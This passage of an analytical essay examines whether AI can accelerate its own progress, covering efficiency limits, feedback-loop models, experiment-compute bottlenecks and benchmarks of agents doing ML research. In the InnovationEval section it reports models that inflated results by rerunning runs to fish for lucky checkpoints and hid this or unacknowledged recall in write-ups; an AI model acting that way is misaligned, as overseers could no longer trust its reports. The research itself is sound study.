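If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning take about 10^24 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. For a model near 10^26 FLOP, a single 100x gain would bring training compute down to the brain's level. A model on the long-run 5x trend, at nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, would need a gain of about 4,000x, or almost two gains of 100x each.

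The comparison is loose because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random parameters. A model also learns far more facts than any person does.

There is no good reason to think the brain is close to the limit of efficiency. Eth and Davidson point out that humans are probably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science and engineering. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI fully automates AI research. That would be enough for three to eight successive gains of 100 times each.

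For the part of this estimate beyond the brain's efficiency, Davidson asked people how much further they thought methods could improve, then had others review the answers. He calls the figures especially speculative and accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than his range. They are informed guesses, so they cannot support a forecast of how many hundredfold gains remain. Still, it would be a surprising coincidence if the ceiling were only one or two steps above current methods.

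Particular parts of the training process may reach their limits much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of a chip's capacity, better ones can at most double efficiency. Parts that AI cannot improve impose a similar limit. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI improves only one, total compute use can fall by at most half. Under such limits, efficiency would grow rapidly for only a short time.

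Data may be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time gain, but developers may be able to keep expanding post-training data, with AI helping to design the exercises. This should work best for tasks a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. They therefore consider progress more likely to accelerate in a narrow set of skills, including improving algorithms, than across everything useful in the wider economy. A laboratory could then measure a hundredfold efficiency gain on coding tests and a much smaller one on work that is harder to grade.

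### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine that includes Parker Whitfill of METR, built a model to test whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They first released the paper in mid-2026 and revised it in September. The strength of the feedback loop is the product of three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

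Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set r, the return to research, at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. The efficiency figure comes from the 2024 study of text prediction. For research effort, they note that the staff of leading laboratories grew 2x to 3x a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3x. The proper average would weight staff and computing capacity by their shares of research spending, since a company that spends well puts more into the inputs that contribute more, but the companies don't publish those shares.

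The effect of efficiency on capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the models in Epoch AI's data, each tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a given increase in efficiency has the same effect. The loop is then strong enough if

1 × (effect of capability on research effort) × 6.5 > 1

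which means that each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%.

How much each additional point in a model's score raises research effort is the least certain of the three quantities, and the only estimate of it is rough. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To meet the 15% threshold, research effort would have had to rise about ninefold.

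Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining in this sense, though the effect per point is probably rising. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were accurate, total research effort would have grown less than fourfold, because labour is only one input.

The threshold depends heavily on past progress. If efficiency has grown 10x a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort 3x, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% estimate clears. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than 3x a year, which would lower r unless efficiency has sped up as well.

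In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say the calibration is very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The calibration leaves out a slower economic loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data.

### Naam's sceptical case

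The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this will cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that AI research agents' impressive results come with sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology.

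Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, a shortfall as large as Naam's would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. This is much less than Anthropic's staff reported, but it overlaps with the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026. The table shows the loop's strength for several productivity gains, first with r at 1 and then with r at 2.1, the value implied by Epoch AI's best guess.

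| Productivity gain from AI over 16 points | Loop strength, r = 1 | Loop strength, r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2x | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Naam is probably right that the loop had not reached 1 over this period, since only the most favourable combination does. His factor of 5 to 10 is much less certain, because it falls at the pessimistic end of the table and describes an average that includes early coding agents of little use to researchers. Writing in September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but METR has since concluded that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

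The best reply to Naam is that a loop weaker than 1 still helps to sustain progress. Let g₀ be the growth rate that people and chips would produce without any help from AI, and s the strength of the loop. Each gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain s times as large, and the total growth rate is

g = g₀ / (1 − s)

If people and chips alone would raise efficiency 3x a year, a loop as strong as Naam estimates, with an s between 0.1 and 0.2, would raise it 3.4x to 3.9x a year. A hundredfold gain would then take about three and a half years instead of 4.2. With an s of 0.56, efficiency would grow about 12x a year and a hundredfold gain would take less than two years.

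Naam himself suggests that laboratories may need better AI just to maintain the pace, and the same formula supports this. If the contribution of people and chips grew at half its former rate, efficiency would grow only 1.7x a year without AI's help. A loop with a strength of 0.56 would raise that to about 3.5x, which is slightly above the old rate but far from explosive growth.

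## Whether scarce compute for experiments limits progress

The feedback equation g = r · h / (1 − r) assumes that research labour is the only input to progress. Epoch AI similarly warns that the rule in its own analysis, that progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, assumes that cognitive labour alone drives efficiency.

Laboratories also need chips to test ideas, because researchers can seldom predict whether a change to a training recipe will help. More or faster researchers may produce more ideas, but they cannot test them without compute. Later improvements are also harder to find, so each may take more experiments than the last. On this view, AI agents would speed up a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips only until they had removed the waste from its experiments, and progress would then slow.

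Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every member of staff. This would raise research labour 900-fold, while compute kept growing at its recent pace. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They still guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. The sample was small, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before agents could do much research.

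Whitfill and colleagues use the strictest version of the objection in their forecast of AI time horizons. They assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, partly because this is plausible and partly because it keeps the model simple. Under this assumption, slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress in proportion, and extra labour cannot prevent this.

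### Combining labour with experiment compute

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. A common one is the Cobb-Douglas form:

research input = L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour and K is experiment compute. The exponents are Ryan Greenblatt's informed guesses. They imply that losing nine tenths of its compute would slow a laboratory's research by a factor of about 2.8. Ten times as much labour with the same compute raises research input by 10^0.55, or about 3.5x, and a thousand times as much raises it about 45x. In this formula, each extra unit of labour adds less than the one before, but research input has no upper limit.

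The constant-elasticity form allows for a ceiling:

research input = (0.5 · L^ρ + 0.5 · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ determines how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case scarce compute limits what any amount of labour can do. When σ is 1, the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table shows how much faster progress would be if labour grew while compute stayed the same, assuming the pace is proportional to research input and both inputs have equal weight.

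| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 6x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2x | 32x | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x | No ceiling |

The middle rows give similar results for a tenfold increase in labour, but clearly different results for a thousandfold increase. The interviewees guessed that 900 times the labour would give a gain of 2x to 20x, which corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.5 and 0.93. Greenblatt's exponents would give 42x, about twice their highest guess.

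*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) responds to an argument from Epoch AI that uses evidence from the rest of the economy. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited labour would speed up progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible. He adds that the manufacturing estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work around the input they have most of.

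In the discussion below Davidson's essay, Greenblatt raises another problem for low elasticities. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would now be so scarce that companies would gain little from more chips and would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on them, but that share is plainly not shrinking. Davidson accepts this point against the simple model. He thinks it is weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to a laboratory's largest training runs, because that number has changed far less than raw compute.

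### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from AI laboratories' own choices. They reasoned that a company trying to keep its costs down will respond to relative prices. If labour becomes more expensive compared with compute, and the two are easy to exchange, the company will buy much more compute per employee. This gives

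ln(K / L) = σ · ln(w / p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. The slope is the elasticity.

The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes.

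Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training, and the result reversed. Although each operation had become cheaper, training runs had grown so much that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not replace such experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and staff strict complements.

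The two versions produce opposite results because they measure different things. A laboratory in 2024 could do far more computation per researcher than one in 2014, but not necessarily more experiments at the scale of its best model.

The data are too weak to decide between them. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate of research compute in particular could be badly wrong.

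The raw-compute result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute for better algorithms, which get more research out of each operation, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this adjustment changes the estimate from substitutes to weak complements. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero in most of the checks.

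The evidence on output has problems too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that researchers often have only average growth rates for software progress, and that counts of a laboratory's own staff and chips omit ideas it takes from outside. It proposes targeted experiments. For instance, a laboratory could give comparable teams different amounts of compute and measure how much each team improves the same training recipe.

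### How much compute past inventions needed

Published innovations provide a more direct but partial test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

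Many of the experiments were small. Those in the original Transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight GPUs and took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, hundreds of thousands of times less than estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used almost no FLOP in total but ran on hardware capable of 5 × 10^16 operations a second.

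Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers working under a cap would probably also have found ways to use less compute, which would have made some of the others possible.

However, the compute used to develop new innovations has been rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x). If the trend continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. But frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year, so the typical experiment has roughly halved in size each year relative to the largest models. This suggests that researchers can keep finding improvements in experiments that are small compared with the largest training runs of the time.

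The catalogue probably understates how much compute it takes to invent new methods, because it counts the experiments in successful papers but leaves out failed ideas, early exploration and later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale. An AI company needs compute for all of these. The catalogue also excludes post-training and the private methods of the companies with the most chips. Barnett has good evidence that a laboratory can discover many methods with little compute, but much less evidence about how much compute it needs to decide which ones to use in its next large model.

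### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought suggest several ways around a shortage of compute for experiments. A difficulty for each approach is that the benefits of some methods appear only in large models.

Laboratories can run smaller experiments and extrapolate. Forethought notes that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Predicting how one method will scale is easier than choosing between methods, but researchers can test two methods at several small model sizes and compare how quickly performance improves with scale. This would have revealed the Transformer's growing advantage over older networks. The comparison fails when a method does nothing useful in small models. For example, one interviewee doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model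 on people's ratings of its answers, would improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Davidson also cites the past decade, when the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. A commenter replied that the number of such experiments may not have fallen at individual laboratories. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each at 0.1% of the new scale, if it spends another $50 million. Davidson suspects that laboratories' total compute grew more slowly than their largest runs, but he is not confident.

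AI systems could also waste fewer experiments by looking for bugs before a run starts, watching it continuously, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear and comparing the result with everything the laboratory has learned. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could bring large gains. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Estimates from manufacturing don't measure such gains in quality.

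Better selection helps least with the largest experiments. According to the Forethought interviews, laboratories already remove most bugs at small scale before a large run, and the main constraint on small experiments is often the time it takes to code them. Abundant labour should therefore allow many more small experiments. A laboratory would still need good judgement to choose which results to test at large scale, and compute to run those tests.

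Experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. This is probably Davidson's most important reply, because it undermines the assumption that one essential input is fixed. But if a laboratory uses the same gain to make its best model more capable, the models in its experiments must also become more capable to stay near the frontier. The efficiency gain then cancels out, as Whitfill and Wu observe, and the number of near-frontier experiments depends only on how the laboratory divides its chips.

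Greenblatt takes a middle position in *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production*. He expects smaller savings for experiments that train a model from scratch. These experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to frontier training runs, so laboratories might have to rely mostly on experiments that start from an existing model or on very small runs. He considers this problem somewhat important, but less so if AI researchers become smarter rather than just more numerous.

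Finally, laboratories can turn to work that needs little compute. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) need no new pretraining run. One interviewee thought that talent limited fine-tuning more than compute did. Scale is less of an obstacle for this work because researchers can do it directly on their strongest model. Exact mathematical shortcuts also avoid this obstacle because they give the same result at any size, though engineers may need many chips to test their speed. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied used negligible FLOP, but nobody has shown that such work could replace the gains from new architectures and pretraining data.

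Davidson calls the choice among these routes a "strongest link" problem, in which only one has to work. That is too optimistic for successive hundredfold gains, since a single route may run out after the first. He settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude (two and a half hundredfold gains) in under a year.

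Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median estimate that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from 2x to 32x. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra compute, an eightfold speed-up would take about 44 times as much labour.

### Waiting for runs to finish

Experiments take time as well as chips, and a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for the results. Suppose half of a project's time goes to coding and analysis and half to waiting for runs. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.8x. Running more experiments at once helps when they are independent, but not when each depends on the result of the last.

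The final training run imposes a separate delay. If efficiency triples each year, a hundredfold gain takes 50 months, and a two-month run would add at most 4% to that. If AI found the same improvements in four months, the run could add 50%. Researchers could keep finding better methods while a model trains, but the feedback loop depends on those methods producing better AI researchers, and that would have to wait until the run finished.

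Forethought points out that companies choose to train models for months, weighing the benefit of finishing sooner against the price of computing power. A company would have a strong reason to shorten its runs if its new model might be outdated within weeks. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, even an endless series would take only three months, though each cut would use up part of the efficiency gain. Training also requires many successive updates to the model, which limits how short a run can be in practice. Training time would probably slow a very rapid acceleration but have little effect on progress at its historical pace.

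### Adding experiments to the feedback model

Suppose again that AI does all the research, so that labour grows at the rate g + h. Experiment compute grows only at the rate h. With Greenblatt's exponents, research input then grows at

0.55 · (g + h) + 0.45 · h = 0.55g + h

Efficiency grows at r times this rate, so

g = r · h / (1 − 0.55r)

If hardware grows 2.5x a year and r is 0.7, efficiency grows about 2.8x a year. With labour as the only input, efficiency grew 8.5x a year at the same values. The need for experiments doubles the time for a hundredfold efficiency gain, from just over two years to 4.4 years.

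The calculation assumes that the laboratory divides its chips between agents and experiments in fixed proportions. Both use the same hardware, so a laboratory that put nearly all its chips into agents would have little compute left for experiments. Under these exponents, the best split is 55% of research compute for agents and 45% for experiments.

If better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, part of g counts as growth in the compute term. When the compute needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as efficiency rises, both inputs grow at g + h and the result is again 8.5x a year. The elasticity of substitution then does not affect the growth rate, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related point that an elasticity describes what extra labour achieves with today's methods, and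 does not by itself show how accumulated ideas will later change both inputs.

Every case in the table has r at 0.7 and hardware growing 2.5x a year. The last column applies if training compute also grows 2.5x a year.

| Assumption about experiments | Annual efficiency gain | Years for 100x efficiency | Years for 100x effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only near-frontier experiments count, and their number stays constant | 1.8x | 8.0 | 3.1 |
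| Strict complements, with no fall in cost from better algorithms | 1.9x | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas, with no fall in cost from better algorithms | 2.8x | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas, with cost falling half as fast as efficiency rises | 4.1x | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Cost falling as fast as efficiency rises | 8.5x | 2.2 | 1.5 |

A shortage of experiment compute hinders a hundredfold gain in efficiency alone much more than a hundredfold gain in effective compute. If hardware keeps growing, effective compute rises a hundredfold in about three years even in the slowest case. If hardware stops growing, efficiency can accelerate only if r exceeds 1 when the compute needed per experiment falls at the full rate, or about 1.8 when it doesn't fall at all.

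The table keeps r the same in every row, which probably makes the near-frontier case look too pessimistic. Estimates of r depend on what counts as research input. Suppose staff grew 2.5x a year in the past, experiment compute 3.3x and efficiency 3x. With Greenblatt's exponents, research input grew 2.8x a year and r is about 1.1. But if only near-frontier experiments count and their number stayed constant, research input grew just 1.7x a year. Explaining the same progress then requires an r of about 2.2, which is high enough for efficiency to accelerate even on fixed hardware.

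Anyone who believes that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck therefore has to explain why efficiency grew so fast while the number of such experiments barely changed. One possible explanation is that the efficiency gains depended on scale. If much of the measured gain came from larger training runs, r is lower, and extra agents could not reproduce that part of past progress without larger runs.

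## What AI agents achieve when they run machine-learning experiments

Extra research labour speeds up progress only if it produces findings worth the chips it uses. To test whether AI agents can produce such findings, several groups have given them a goal and some GPUs and compared their results with people's.

An agent running machine-learning experiments goes through a human researcher's usual cycle of proposing a change, coding it, running it, reading the result and choosing the next experiment. Much of this is easy to automate. An agent can edit a script in minutes, restart a crashed run overnight and work through forty values of a setting one after another. Judgement matters more in choosing what to test and in reading the results. Two runs of the same script with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) end at slightly different losses, so a small gain may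 be luck. A good idea can also fail because the agent tested it badly.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), an analysis of agents' logs, measures how often agents misread results. It covers 310 experiments from eight agent runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Of the results that agents read as improvements, only 16% beat the run's best so far, but later experiments built on 91%. Of the results they read as no improvement, 1% were real gains. The agents therefore wasted compute mainly by building on false gains rather than by discarding real ones.

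### Where the speedrun's gains came from

Entrants in the speedrun cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up achieved over 77 records by 36 contributors. The competition's long public history makes it a convenient test for agents, and METR (2026) included a constrained version among five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released the model.

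In April 2026, METR published a classification of the 77 records by how hard each idea would have been to think of, made with help from an AI coding agent. A shallow change might be switching to a new software library or adjusting a setting, while a moderate one takes some expertise to adapt. Shallow and moderate changes together produced a speed-up of about 21x, nearly nine tenths of the total on a logarithmic scale.

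METR also traced where the ideas came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the speedrun only 1.6x. An agent can read papers and try the methods they describe, so this looks encouraging for automation, although somebody had to invent those methods first. Easy imports also became scarcer. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

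That early invention was Muon, an optimizer (the rule that updates a model's parameters during training). Chinese developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are far larger than the speedrun's model. Small experiments can therefore produce methods that work on much larger models, at least when people run the experiments.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) reports improvements of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them. The largest came from the Aster system, which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting low-level GPU code. Another system, Station, found that the compiled program had failed to apply one of its settings for months, a bug every human entrant had missed.

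METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. But recent human records are not very different, so four cases cannot show that agents are worse at finding deep ideas. The teams also did not disclose how many attempts failed or how much the agents spent on compute.

AI agents in 2025 had difficulty reproducing even known improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) consists of 19 tasks, in each of which an agent must reproduce a speedrun record, starting from the script behind the previous one. Agents running on models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled even when given hints in the form of pseudocode or a description like one in a research paper.

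### Ten thousand runs

A year later, agents could beat the human record on one track of the speedrun. This track counts training steps instead of minutes, and entrants may change only the optimizer, the model's starting values and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company ran two agents for two weeks in the spring, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7.

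The agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. Claude's best recipe reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, this 2% reduction in steps cost about $35,000 in computing, though Prime Intellect ran the agents on chips that would otherwise have been idle.

The agents also had a lot of help. Prime Intellect's staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and Claude kept stopping to ask for directions despite instructions to continue. More importantly, both agents could read other people's entries. The winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human entrant had just published, and Claude found it only because a restart made it recheck the latest entries. In a separate trial, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither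 agent improved on the baseline.

In August, Prime Intellect ran a cleaner test, which it describes in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It gave 18 models a standard recipe that needed 3,290 steps and cut off their internet access. The models made 153 runs, each on eight H200 chips. The best human entry at the time had a claimed total of 2,600 steps, so the models had to cut 690 steps to match it.

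| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5's result suggests how much other people's entries had helped it in the spring, when it could read them and reached 2,950 steps. However, it also had far more time and compute then.

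Fable 5 made progress without that help. Its best run used about 1,700 GPU-hours, worth roughly $4,200 at the same assumed price, plus the cost of running the model. It got down to 3,010 steps after one day, then took more than another week to save about as many steps as it had on the first day. The final recipe is 1.21 times as efficient as the one it started with. A hundredfold gain would take about 25 successive improvements of that size, and this one had already used up much of the gain available from the optimizer alone.

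None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models found similar ideas, all close to published ones, and Prime Intellect attributes the large differences in their scores to how well they experimented. Weaker models dropped a whole line of work after one bad run or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against an idea. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results using several seeds, and retried failed ideas after the training recipe had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together.

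The ranking is approximate. Two runs of the same model could be 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of each and continued the most promising. The company also thinks methods tuned for this race may not be useful in real model training.

Agents did much worse on NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the AI company Intology. They worked for about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips with no internet, and Prime Intellect reports that they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on which stretch of human progress the agents have to repeat. If a model has already learned the relevant methods in training, it can recover much of that progress without discovering anything. METR started agents from an old five-minute record and found that their training data had contaminated the test.

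### What an improvement costs

An agent that finds a 1% improvement is useful only if it costs less than a person who could find the same one. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing the two using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the human for larger ones.

METR first estimated the human price. Two frequent entrants in the speedrun described how long their records had taken, and an AI model estimated the effort behind the others. Both methods pointed to around 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. If G(x) is the percentage improvement an agent achieves by spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the value of x at which

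G(x) = x / 2,500

METR then ran six agents from record 78, giving each up to $10,000 and five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated their runs. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. At the estimated price, people would have achieved a speedup of about 4% with $10,000.

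These horizons depend heavily on how much it costs people to find a 1% improvement, which is very uncertain. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be only $120 if that cost were $1,000, and $14,400 if it were $10,000. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would have led to much larger final improvements.

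The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for around 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Much of the rest was too specific to the speedrun. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was almost at the target, which saves time in the speedrun but would be brittle elsewhere. The maintainer thought the best idea was a faster way to load training data, also from GPT-5.5.

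METR's interviews indicate that the cost for humans to achieve a 1% improvement hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. The two entrants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, and one thought ideas were the bottleneck. At this small scale, labour seems scarcer than compute, so capable agents could help a lot.

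METR explains why agents do well at first and then stall by comparing them to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They strip those branches quickly and cheaply, but a second picker of the same height finds nothing left to pick. Results from RE-Bench, an older METR benchmark, are consistent with this explanation. According to *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, people and agents worked on RE-Bench's seven research tasks under the same conditions, and the agents of 2024 did better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones.

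If the comparison is right, a laboratory cannot sustain progress just by running more copies of one agent. Each new model must find improvements that the last one could not. There is some evidence of this, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars, whereas the older models had stopped early.

### Asking agents for a new method

Most of the speedrun's gains come from tuning and recombining known methods. Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether agents can invent new ones. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They chose a technique that human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes during post-training. They then asked models that had never seen the SDPO paper to develop a new method that would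 improve on the same strong baseline.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

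Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns at all. A laboratory that has to check every claim by hand loses some of the labour that agents are supposed to save.

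The test did not fairly measure whether newer models could invent the method, because the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. No model matched the published result, even with this kind of help. The models therefore seem to have trouble executing a difficult idea as well as thinking of one.

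InnovationEval has so far used only one invention, and agents might do better on another. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

An AI model outperformed human experts on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test published the same month. The test is designed to measure part of research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It supplies the problem and measures the other two skills.

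The evaluation has eight private tasks, including selecting pretraining data, training small language models and fine-tuning existing ones. The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes each experiment in words to a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. The researcher can use 40 hours of GPU time, running one experiment at a time, and its thinking is limited only by a 120-hour time limit.

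Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure is the
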